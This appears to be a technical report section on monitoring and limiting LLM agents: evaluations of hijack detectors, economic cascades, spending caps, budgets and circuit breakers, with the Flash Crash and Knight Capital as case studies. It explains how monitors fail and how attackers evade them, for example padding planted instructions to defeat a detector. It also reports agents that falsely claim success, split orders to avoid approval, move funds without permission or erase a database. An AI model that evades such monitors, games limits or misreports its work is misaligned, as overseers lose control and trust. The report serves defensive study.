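Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven published evaluations of such detectors, including those of Trajectory Guard, TraceAegis and TrajAD, and the one in Zavrak's study. In tests that mixed healthy and abnormal sessions, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the sessions. No evaluation varied that share, and six included no test on data from a second source. Only one tested a detector against attackers who adapted to it. The audit was not a systematic review and may have missed relevant work.

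The researchers then trained several simple detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions in five fields, including banking and medicine. They set each detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data and did not adjust it afterwards.

| What the detector reads | AUROC | Precision if 2% are attacks | AUROC when all tools are unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as session length and length of tool answers | 0.830 | 0.054 | 0.830 |
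| Behaviour and how often the agent calls each tool | 0.879 | 0.076 | 0.787 |
| Behaviour and the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.238 | 0.674 |

The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one at a 2% attack rate. AUROC does not reflect this ratio because it compares one attacked session with one healthy session at a time, regardless of how rare attacks are. A value of 0.879 means a healthy session scores higher than an attacked one in about 12% of these pairs. At a 2% attack rate there are 49 healthy sessions for each attacked one, so on average about six of them score higher than it does.

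Precision also depended on the kind of healthy session in the test. It was 0.117 with only ordinary healthy sessions and 0.039 with only "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. A precision figure therefore needs to come with a description of the healthy sessions as well as the attack rate.

Two other detectors, which read the full text of each session, scored almost perfectly on AgentDrift. But the text contained clues that had nothing to do with hijacking. For instance, "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary healthy training sessions and in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones.

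### Unfamiliar tools

Operators often change an agent's tools after training its detector. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding the names of some tools during the test. When every tool was familiar, the detector that used the sequence of tools performed best of the three, and the one that used only behaviour performed worst. The ranking changed when about half the calls went to unfamiliar tools, and it had completely reversed when no tools were familiar (see the last column of the table). Meanwhile, the sequence detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%.

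The two weaker detectors had not learned how to treat unfamiliar tools, because the training data contained none. Hiding tool names at random during training largely solved the problem. A sequence detector trained this way kept an AUROC of 0.794 when none of the tools were familiar, and its false-alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. New tasks with the same tools caused little trouble. A similar test on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues used for MELON, did not consistently reproduce the reversal, so the effect may be weaker outside synthetic data.

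A detector can also depend on a feature that the attacker controls. In AgentDrift, attacked sessions tended to contain shorter tool answers. Adding 1,200 characters to each planted instruction cut the sequence detector's catch rate from 68% to zero. AgentDrift did not test whether the longer instructions would still have fooled the agent.

### From one benchmark to another

All the detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than guessing on AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the AgentDojo sessions contained a usable signal. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks and definition of a hijack, and the study cannot show which difference caused the failure.

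AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, did transfer. It gives a language model the user's original request and a record of the agent's actions, and has it judge whether the latest step serves an aim that did not come from the user. It needs no training on either benchmark, and it excludes tool outputs, so text planted in them does not reach it directly. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930. This result may be too favourable because Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo.

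Although the monitor ranked sessions well, its alarms were unreliable. With Llama, it flagged 90% of the hijacked sessions and 17% of the healthy ones, for a precision of 0.096 at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of the healthy sessions, and precision rose to 0.320. That estimate is rough (95% interval 0.203 to 0.591) because the test had only 392 healthy sessions. On AgentDrift, the same combination flagged 31% of the healthy sessions, and precision was 0.054. The choice of model and the type of work can therefore affect a monitor's usefulness as much as its design does.

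### How to use a weak detector

Like a trend-based control, a detector needs testing and recalibrating whenever the agent's tools change, even modestly. Three of the six steps in a purchasing session use email, so replacing the email service would make half the agent's calls unfamiliar, which is about the level at which the rankings crossed.

Adjusting the threshold alone may not be enough. Abbasi and colleagues reset each detector's threshold using 200 unlabelled sessions from a new field, so that it raised alarms as often as before. This lowered the false-alarm rate of the detector that counted tool calls from 50–72% to 22–31%. The sequence detector then caught only 12–27% of attacks when they were rare. Retraining on sessions with the new tools would address the cause.

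The response should also match the alarm's accuracy. If attackers hijacked 2% of the purchasing agent's 200 daily sessions, the detector with an 80% detection rate and a 20% false-alarm rate would raise about 42 alarms a day. Pausing the agent for a 30-minute review each time would take 21 hours, more than twice its working day. Holding only the payment for a four-second automatic check would delay the day's orders by less than three minutes in total. For that check, the harness could compare the bank account with the company's own records or run the step again without the user's request, as MELON does.

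This works only if the alarm comes before the payment in the fifth step. Zavrak and Abbasi and colleagues scored finished sessions, so their figures apply to audits after the fact. A detector that sees only the first four steps has less data and may perform worse.

A weak detector's low precision can be acceptable if a second check removes most of the false alarms at little cost. Agent-Sentry, one of the systems in the audit, runs a fast classifier or rules first and a language-model judge last. If AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the 212 alarms from the earlier example and performed as it did on AgentDojo, it would keep 14 of the 16 true alarms and only 7 of the 196 false ones, raising precision from 7.5% to about 65%. The expensive model would read only a fifth of the sessions.

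That calculation assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. They may well flag the same harmless sessions, in which case the second check removes fewer false alarms. At the monitor's AgentDrift rates, precision would reach only about 19% even if the mistakes were unrelated.

The second check must also be good at recognising the fault. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claim success after failing a task. A simple text classifier, taking about one millisecond per session, flagged 10% of the sessions and found 72% of these false claims. Half its alarms were true. The best language-model judge took about four seconds per session and found only 13% with the same number of alarms. If that judge reviewed the classifier's alarms for this fault, it would probably discard many of the true ones. A lookup in the company's list of approved bank accounts would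 be a better second check on a payment, because it does not depend on how the session looks.

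## How economic harm from agents builds up

An agent can cause a ruinous loss without taking a single action that looks wrong. Suppose the purchasing company requires a manager's approval for any order above €1,000. An agent that places unneeded €400 orders all day never reaches that limit, because the limit covers only one part of the loss:

loss = cost per action × actions per hour × hours until the stop × number of agents × knock-on factor

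The knock-on factor is the average number of harmful actions that result from each original one, counting the original. Suppose ten copies of the agent each place 20 unneeded orders in an hour, and each order leads another company's agent to place one more of the same size, giving a knock-on factor of 2. If each order loses €400, the total loss is 400 × 20 × 1 × 10 × 2 = €160,000, although every order is for an ordinary amount.

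Economic harm therefore takes three forms: one agent can quickly spend or trade wrongly, many copies can make the same error at the same time, and agents can react to one another in a cascade.

### One agent that spends at speed

The best-documented loss caused by a single agent comes from the security company Mandiant. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 paid calls in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted business transactions, and no attacker was involved. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds that the agent had come across a corrupted empty value in a ledger. The record-formatting tool failed, and the agent kept trying to correct it. The average call cost little more than $3, so checking the price of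 each call would probably have found nothing unusual.

A control has to count an agent's calls as the agent makes them, because a bill arrives too late to stop a runaway loop. In *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, Wiggers describes an agent that set up $6,531 of oversized infrastructure in 24 hours, and relays a warning that cloud billing lags about a day behind spending. At $50,000 an hour, a day's losses would reach $1.2 million.

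Thefts also show how fast metered spending can grow, although they are not agent errors. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a case in which someone used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, costing nearly $1 million. The research organisation METR lost $600,000 in free credits to a thief over three weeks, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. METR did not notice because its own experiments use so many calls, and it had no way to set a spending limit on its keys. Anomaly-based controls would have the same difficulty detecting a runaway agent wherever heavy use is normal.

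No one knows how often agents lose money. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) reviewed 7,246 public incident reports for the security company Cyera and found 188 cases in which an AI system caused harm without an attacker. They report 19 cases of financial harm in their text but 10 in their chart. They acknowledge that the collection favours dramatic incidents. It also includes a user's report that Claude Code moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency tied to the dollar, without permission between two of the user's own wallets, so the money stayed with its owner.

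Deleted data can cost more than a runaway bill, but published accounts rarely estimate the cost. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that a programming agent took nine seconds to erase the database and backups of PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software. It relies on the founder's account and gives no figure for the loss.

Most of the other loss stories are anecdotes. In Kommersant's *ИИ-агенты провалили задания*, a social media user describes a small shop that lost about 40,000 roubles because AI-written code let customers reuse discount codes. SC Media's *AI security’s cost bottleneck isn’t tokens* relays a claim that a company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month, and calls it an "extreme anecdote". Even if the figure is right, the spending came from employees without usage limits, not from a runaway agent.

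### Many copies with the same error

Running several copies of an agent can make losses happen at the same time, although the average loss per copy stays the same. Suppose the purchasing company runs ten copies, and each has a 1% chance per day of an error that costs €8,000. The expected loss is €800 a day whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, all ten copies will practically never fail on the same day. If the copies always fail together because they share a model, a prompt and a catalogue, the company loses €80,000 about once every 100 days.

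Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for partly shared behaviour in a market. It concerns the part of each agent's trade that is not a response to the gap between the price and the true value:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance for one agent, ρ is the average correlation between agents and N is their number. Adding agents shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. When Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, the variance could not fall below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. Using any number of such models would thus reduce the variance only about as much as using two independent ones. More capable models were more alike, while models from the same provider were not significantly more alike than others. A company that spreads its agents over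 several providers may therefore gain less protection than it expects.

Shared behaviour can also be useful. In simulated markets with an accurate signal of the true value, prices stayed closer to that value as the share of language-model traders grew. The result reversed when every trader read eight comments per round claiming that the signal was 25–30% too high. With only language-model traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. The comments also told the traders to use the lower estimate, so the test partly measured how readily models follow planted instructions. Each condition had only three runs.

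In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three recent models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) one fake headline, and all three sold their whole position in a stock. In a simulated market with 400 agents that decided in the same way, the headline caused a crash in every run. Each agent placed only one sell order, but all the orders arrived within one decision cycle.

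### How a cascade multiplies a loss

If each harmful action in a cascade sets off R others on average, one action leads to R in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on:

expected total = 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R), for R below 1

If R is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. A real cascade still ends when the money, the stock or the supply of agents runs out.

A control that blocks only some of the follow-on actions can still make a large difference:

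| R | Expected total | Expected total if a control blocks one in five follow-on actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 1.1 | No finite bound | 8.3 |

An investigator measures R by tracing the further harmful actions that each action in a set of harmful actions triggered, then dividing the number of triggered actions by the number in the set. Suppose 50 unneeded orders triggered 45 harmful actions by other companies' agents, so R is 0.9. If the number triggered by each order varies at random (a Poisson distribution), the 95% interval for R runs from about 0.64 to 1.16. The expected total could then be as low as 2.8, or it could be unbounded.

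Missing records make the estimate worse. A company that can trace only 30% of the follow-on actions would measure an R of 0.27 and expect a total of 1.4 instead of 10. It could also overestimate R by counting purchases that a supplier's agent would have made anyway. R can also change during a cascade, for example when suppliers run out of stock, so an estimate from a past incident may not fit the next one.

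For instructions that spread from agent to agent, R is roughly the number of agents that read a message multiplied by the chance that each one obeys it and passes it on. Wang and Saxena calculate from published attack rates that one compromised agent can start an outbreak in a channel with ten readers, even with the most resistant frontier model in the benchmark they used. That implies a success rate of at least about 10% per reader. But Shaikh and Montaruli's poisoned tools succeeded in only 0.4% of runs with Claude Fable 5, which would give an R of 0.04 for ten readers. The attacks differ, so R for the same channel could be above 1 or far below it, depending on which attack is used.

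### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented cascade among automated traders happened on May 6, 2010, long before language-model agents. According to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the US securities and futures regulators (the SEC and the CFTC), the main share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon. They then fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly.

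MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces a summary of the regulators' findings. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program sold the 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale by the same company had taken more than five hours to reach that number.

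High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. At 2:41 p.m. they began to sell, and the price fell by about 3% in four minutes. The mutual fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. That volume alone justified selling about 2,400 more contracts under the program's 9% rule, although hardly anyone new was buying. The value of waiting buy orders fell to less than 1% of its morning level.

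At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. During the pause, selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., so the cascade ended without anyone stopping the program that helped start it.

The E-Mini recovered after a pause across its whole market, but this did not immediately help individual shares. The first price falls had triggered many trading firms' own automatic pauses, which made the shortage of buyers worse. Some firms then withdrew from the market altogether, and buyers for certain shares disappeared. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' earlier values, some for a penny and others for as much as $100,000 a share. The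 exchanges later cancelled these trades.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some people in the industry doubt the regulators' explanation. The US Department of Justice also charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, in 2015. According to Encyclopedia.pub, he had placed thousands of E-Mini orders just before the crash, and the charges included spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause led to the rally, but this is uncertain because there is no second crash without a pause to compare it with.

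### What carries over to language-model agents

Purchasing agents could easily repeat the selling program's mistake. The program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, when much of that volume was a reaction to its own selling. Purchasing agents that treat rising orders as a sign of scarcity might likewise buy more because other agents are buying. Separate pauses could also cause harm here, since a supplier's agent might react badly if several customers' agents suddenly stopped ordering.

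The five-second pause would work less well on purchasing agents. One exchange ran all E-Mini trading and could halt it for everyone at once, but agents that buy through emails, catalogues and payment services have no common operator. The pause was also long compared with the trading programs' reaction times, whereas it might have no effect on a purchasing agent that handles one order every three minutes. The exchanges cancelled the extreme trades afterwards, but nobody can cancel emails that an agent has already sent.

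Wang and Saxena simulated a crash about the size of the one in 2010. When they added 400 agents whose model sells as prices fall, the largest price drop grew from 9.2% to 17.3% with no attacker involved. In separate tests with a fake headline, the trading pause that US exchanges now apply to large stocks never started in 300 runs. Automatic halts and loss limits outside the model removed both effects. These results depend on how the simulated market sets prices and who else trades in it. A survey, *Agentic Trading* (2026), describes such simulations as more useful for generating hypotheses than for predicting what a real market will do.

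Agents can also harm one another without a crash. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested agents in markets where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as with car repairs. Over repeated rounds, sellers got away with widespread fraud because buyers looked mostly at the price. Each price was acceptable, so a control that checked only prices would have missed the fraud too.

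### Signals for a whole market of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose circuit breakers for markets in which agents trade with one another. The Google DeepMind researchers are mainly concerned that many limited agents could together reach general intelligence, but their three example signals also apply to economic cascades:

- **Transaction frequency** is the number of transactions between agents in a given time. A rapid rise can be the start of a cascade.
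- **Concentration of resources** is the share of computing power or other resources that one group of agents holds.
- **The rate of new tools** is how quickly agents in the network create tools they did not have before.

The proposed response is tiered. At the lowest tier, the market raises transaction costs or limits the call rate for the fastest agents or for one part of the market. At the highest, it pauses all non-essential agent activity. A halt automatically triggers analysis of the anomaly, and full operation resumes only after someone has classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

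All of this is an untested proposal. Tomašev and colleagues give no numerical thresholds, detection rates or false-alarm rates, and they acknowledge that many of their measures do not yet exist in practice.

They also expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, for example by spreading out a burst of transactions, so they recommend changing the thresholds and keeping them secret. But secrecy creates uncertainty. After the Flash Crash, trading firms told regulators that they had not known which trades the exchanges would cancel, and the regulators concluded that such uncertainty can make firms less willing to trade. A market operator could publish what happens during a halt and how trading resumes, while keeping the exact trigger secret.

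### Signals for the purchasing agent

The terms of the loss formula suggest five more specific signals. A company can compute some of them from its own records, but others require data from many companies.

| Signal | How to compute it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Money committed per minute | Value of orders and payments the agent has issued, whether or not a bill has arrived | The company |
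| Unsettled exposure | Value committed, minus what has been settled or cancelled | The company for its own orders; the payment provider across companies |
| Retries | Repeated attempts at a call that has failed | The harness |
| Similarity across agents | Share of agents that take the same action within a short period | The company for its own copies; a platform or payment provider across companies |
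| Depth of call chains | Number of agents between a person's request and the resulting action | Only a platform that tracks requests from one company to the next |

Money committed per minute measures the speed of the loss. The purchasing agent normally commits about €133 a minute, so even a brief loop that places one €400 order a second stands out. Unsettled exposure is the amount still at risk after a stop. If payments take two working days to settle, about €160,000 is outstanding at any time, and stopping the agent does not recover it.

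Retries can reveal a loop before it becomes expensive. If 5% of calls to the catalogue fail at random, five failures in a row will happen by chance about once in 3.2 million attempts. At the rate Mandiant's accounting agent ran, five calls would take about a second and cost around $17. Failures aren't random when the catalogue is offline, but pausing the agent is sensible then too. The retry counter should group attempts by what the agent is trying to do, because an agent may reword its inputs each time. Payments need special care because a call that times out may still have gone through, and repeating it could pay the supplier twice.

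The more levels of delegation a chain of agents has, the further an error can spread. If each agent passes a task to three others, five rounds of delegation produce 243 tasks at the last level. The purchasing company sees only the supplier's agent it contacts directly, so to measure the chain's depth, somebody has to attach a shared identifier to the original request and require every later agent to pass it on. A deep chain is not itself evidence of harm, because complicated products often need many suppliers.

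Similar behaviour among agents is hard to interpret because they sometimes have a good reason to act alike. For example, many purchasing agents may order the same gloves on one morning because the price has dropped. Similarity is a more informative signal when it involves something that should rarely change, such as where payments are sent.

Suppose an intruder replaces the main supplier's bank account details in a catalogue that 30 companies use. A company that checks its own records can block its payment, but it cannot tell that others are affected. The payment provider can see 30 customers paying the same new account within an hour. It does not know whether the supplier has changed banks, so it could hold the payments while it calls the supplier on a number from its older records.

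## Hard limits

Software outside the model enforces hard limits. They need no baseline, so they work on an agent's first day and right after a change of model or tools, when the other controls still need recalibrating. But most hard limits treat good and bad actions alike.

### Six kinds of limit

| Limit | Example for the purchasing agent | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | No more than €20,000 in any 60 minutes | The money lost before somebody intervenes |
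| Rate limit | No more than two payments a minute | The speed of the loss |
| Step and time limits | A session ends after 12 steps or 10 minutes | Loops within one task |
| Allowlist | Payments only to approved bank accounts; calls only to the catalogue, email and payment service | Where money and data can go |
| Approval | A manager must approve any order above €1,000 | Single large or irreversible actions |
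| Expiry | Permission to pay lapses after an hour unless the company renews it | How long an unsupervised agent can keep acting |

Each of these limits can prevent some problems that another can't. A step limit ends a session in which the agent searches the catalogue endlessly, but it doesn't cap how much money the agent can move in a single step. If an intruder changes the main supplier's bank details, only the allowlist in the table would stop the payments.

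Expiry works like a dead-man's switch. If the company's monitoring system crashes and nothing renews the permission, the agent loses it within the hour without a stop command. At its usual pace, the agent can still place up to 20 orders in that time, worth €8,000.

An approval step is useful only if the agent cannot approve its own request. *Concordat* (2026) describes a framework for building agents in which the model can request approval, but a function supplied by the application grants or denies it.

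Somebody also has to choose the cap, which takes only a rough estimate of normal spending. The purchasing agent normally spends €8,000 an hour, so a cap of €20,000 leaves room for a busy hour. The cap holds even if the estimate is wrong, but one that is too low can also cause problems. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) notes that usage limits can cut off an interaction halfway and waste what the user has already spent on it. For the purchasing agent, the worst place to stop is between the payment in the fifth step and the confirmation in the sixth, because a manager who hears nothing may order the same gloves again.

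### Why a limit belongs outside the model

An operator could write the limit into the agent's instructions instead, but then it holds only if the model obeys it. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested how well agents keep to a budget that they can see. A team of three agents running GPT-6 Sol had 20 commands to share on a programming task. Heng ran the task five times under each condition:

| Condition | Runs over budget | Commands issued |
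|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Team sees the running count | 4 of 5 | Median of 29 |
| Harness refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | Exactly 20 |

Enforcement did not slow the work, with an average progress score of 0.874 with the enforced limit and 0.860 without it. The test was small, covering five runs of one task with one model, and a harness that blocks the 21st command will always stop at 20. The more useful result is that accurate information alone did not keep the team within its budget.

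The enforcing software also has to control every route to the thing it limits. If the purchasing agent's payments all pass through one gateway that holds the bank credentials, a spending cap there covers them all. But if the agent also has a company card number in its files, it can spend without the gateway recording anything.

### The most an agent can lose

For a single agent, the loss from a fault has a simple upper bound:

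maximum loss = rate of spending × time until the stop takes effect + in-flight actions

Suppose the purchasing agent malfunctions and makes two payments of €400 a second, or €800 a second in total. The table shows the loss under four arrangements, assuming that a reviewer takes 30 minutes to stop the agent if no cap stops it sooner:

| Control | Time until the stop | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Review only | 30 minutes | €1,440,000 |
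| Review, with a limit of two payments a minute | 30 minutes | €24,000 |
| Cap of €20,000, counting payments when the agent issues them | 25 seconds | €20,000 |
| The same cap, counting payments 10 seconds later | 35 seconds | €28,000 |

The rate limit reduces the first term of the formula. The cap shortens the time in proportion to the agent's speed, so a faster agent loses the same €20,000. The last row shows the effect of in-flight actions. If the gateway counts a payment only when the bank confirms it, the agent can issue another 20 payments before the counted total reaches the cap.

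If the €20,000 hourly allowance resets at the start of each hour, an agent that malfunctions 25 seconds before eleven o'clock can spend €40,000 in 50 seconds. A rolling window, which always adds up the last 60 minutes, prevents this. An agent that nobody stops could still spend €20,000 an hour, or €200,000 over the ten-hour day, so the company also needs the daily limit of €100,000.

### Fifty agents and one budget

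A cap can fail completely when several agents share it. Suppose 50 copies of the purchasing agent share a budget with €900 left, and each tries to place a €900 order. If every harness reads the balance before any of them updates it, all 50 orders go through and the company spends €45,000. Each harness then subtracts €900 from the balance it read and writes back zero, so the record shows a fully spent budget but no overspending.

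The fault lies in the gap between reading the balance and changing it. The cure is to reserve the money before the payment, in one indivisible operation:

if balance ≥ 900, then balance = balance − 900; otherwise refuse

A database can run the check and the subtraction as one step, so that no other request comes between them. The first agent gets the €900, and the other 49 get a refusal.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reproduced the failure with three sub-agents that shared a budget large enough for two model calls. When each sub-agent checked the balance before its call and recorded the cost afterwards, they overspent in all 30 trials. When the program reserved the money under a lock, which lets only one sub-agent change the balance at a time, they overspent in none of 30. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the failure happens but not how often it would happen elsewhere.

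Agents also overrun their budgets outside experiments. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent frameworks and confirmed 63 budget overruns between 2023 and 2026. The wider collection of 110 reports includes 11 about agents that delegate to several sub-agents at once. Khan looked specifically for overruns, so these counts do not measure how common they are.

Some widely used safeguards check spending too late or count steps or turns instead. Khan ran a retry loop with a two-cent cap under five existing set-ups, and all five overspent in all 30 runs. Three limited only the number of steps or turns, not the cost of each one. The other two tracked money but checked it after each call, so the call that broke the cap had already gone through. For a single agent, a four-line counter that reserved the estimated cost before each call worked as well as Khan's much larger program.

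When the price of a call is uncertain, the program can reserve too much or too little. In the locked test with three sub-agents, it reserved about a third more than a call cost, so only one sub-agent could make its call, although the budget would have covered two. Khan's default method of estimating prices reserved 6.2 times the true cost on average. A more exact method reduced this to about 1.0 to 1.1 times but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. Reservations can be too small for models that reason before they answer, because providers charge for hidden text that the limit on output does not cover. The purchasing agent's orders avoid this uncertainty because the catalogue gives the price.

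For payments that time out, *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) proposes keeping the maximum charge reserved until there is proof of the outcome. If the proof shows that the payment had no effect, the money returns to the budget. If nobody can ever establish the outcome, the budget permanently loses the reserved amount. Each payment also has a fixed identifier, so a retry counts as the same payment.

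### Small amounts and many agents

An agent can get past a limit on single orders by splitting a large order into smaller ones. If orders above €1,000 need approval, the agent can buy €4,000 worth of gloves without approval by placing five orders of €800. It doesn't need bad intent to do this, because smaller orders are an obvious way to complete its task after the harness rejects a large one with an error message. The approval rule should therefore apply to the total of all orders for the same item and the same manager over a day or a week.

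A per-agent limit has a similar weakness, because the total allowed grows with the number of agents. Ten copies capped at €20,000 an hour each can together spend €200,000 an hour. An agent that can start sub-agents could raise its own total, unless it and its sub-agents all draw on one budget that belongs to the owner.

One way to share such a budget is to divide it in advance. *Agent Contracts* (2026) suggests holding back 10–15% for unexpected costs, dividing the rest among the agents, and returning any unused amounts to a common pool. With 10% held back, ten copies that share €20,000 would start with €1,800 each, enough for four average orders. In a follow-up test, Heng gave one agent 14 of the 20 commands and another the remaining 6, and the team stayed within the limit in all five runs. Its progress score was 0.960, higher than with a shared count, but the two set-ups also differed in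 another check, so the division may not explain the higher score.

The software that divides a budget can itself have faults. *Concordat* takes a sub-agent's allowance out of its parent's, so that two agents can't spend the same money. But version 0.0.3 accepted negative allowances, which let a parent increase its own budget by assigning one to a sub-agent. That version also kept running after the dollar budget ran out. Version 0.0.4 fixed both faults. An operator should test a limit with impossible values as well as large ones before relying on it.

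### The software circuit breaker

A software circuit breaker stops a program from repeatedly calling a service that keeps failing. It sits between the agent and one tool, and it has three states, named after an electrical circuit:

1. **Closed.** Calls go through, and the breaker counts failures in a row. A successful call sets the count back to zero.
2. **Open.** After, say, five failures in a row, the breaker refuses every call immediately, without contacting the tool. This lasts for a fixed time, such as one minute.
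3. **Half-open.** When the minute is over, the breaker lets one trial call through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes and normal work resumes. If it fails, the breaker opens for another minute.

One accounting agent's retries cost about $50,000 in less than an hour. A circuit breaker that counted each failed attempt would have allowed five calls at first and then one a minute, or about 65 in an hour, costing around $220.

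A circuit breaker that counts errors does not stop harmful calls that succeed. Payments to a stranger's account go through without an error, so the breaker stays closed and allows more of them. An operator can have it count other events, such as calls the allowlist refuses, but in the half-open state the breaker still lets a trial call through. For a payment tool, that call is a real payment, and its success shows only that the tool works, since the agent may still be misbehaving. For tools that move money, it is safer to leave a tripped breaker open until a person closes it.

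### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes despite having several limits in place, according to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

Knight used an automatic router that broke customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012, it installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers because a technician missed one. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the old function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched the old function on.

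On August 1, orders with this setting started the old function on the eighth server. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders long after it had filled the originals. From 212 customer orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in the other 74.

Each of Knight's safeguards had a gap:

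- The account that collected the unmatched trades had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to any automatic stop. At the average pace of that morning, the positions would have passed this limit in about a second.
- The main risk monitor relied on people watching a screen. It did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.
- A price control capped orders at 9.5% from the market price. It did not apply to the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened.
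- Nothing compared the orders that left the router with those that entered it. Such a comparison needs no model of normal trading to notice that 212 orders have become millions.

From about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system also sent Knight staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

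Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading, at an average cost of about $10 million a minute. In one attempt they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, so those servers started running the old function too. The SEC concluded that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. A cap connected to the router would have stopped the orders before anyone understood the cause.

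### Rules for trading firms

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), published in the Federal Register, requires a broker's controls to be designed to stop orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds before they enter the market. These thresholds apply to each customer's total and to the broker's own. The broker must also block orders that appear to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size. The release on GovInfo requires these controls to be under the broker's direct and exclusive control. An AI agent's limits should similarly be out of the agent's reach.

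In its own review, Knight had concluded that it complied with the rule, but it had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. The rule does not specify how high a threshold should be. SEC staff leave that to the broker's "reasonable business judgment", according to Mondaq.

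Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) more specifically requires a "kill functionality" that lets a trading firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange it uses. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a clarification from the EU's markets regulator, describes it as an emergency measure. To cancel only some orders, the firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each one. The purchasing company would need the same kind of record to cancel only one faulty agent's orders.

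Article 15 requires firms to apply limits on price, value, volume and the number of messages before sending an order. Firms must count each order towards these limits as soon as they send it, whereas Knight's position limits did not include outstanding orders. Firms must also count how often a trading strategy has run. After a set number of repetitions, the trading system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on, like a circuit breaker without an automatic half-open state.

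### Do trading halts work?

Exchanges apply hard limits to whole markets. A trading halt, also called a circuit breaker, pauses trading when prices fall by a set amount. *Critical Market Crashes*, a 2003 review, presents the usual arguments that halts give brokers time to contact their clients and collect new instructions or money, and give investors time to think. The rebound after the five-second pause in the Flash Crash fits this view.

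The main argument against halts is that traders may rush to sell before one begins, which can cause the fall that the halt was meant to prevent. *Critical Market Crashes* also notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict halts in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses in that year's crash. This comparison is weak evidence because these markets might have fallen further without halts.

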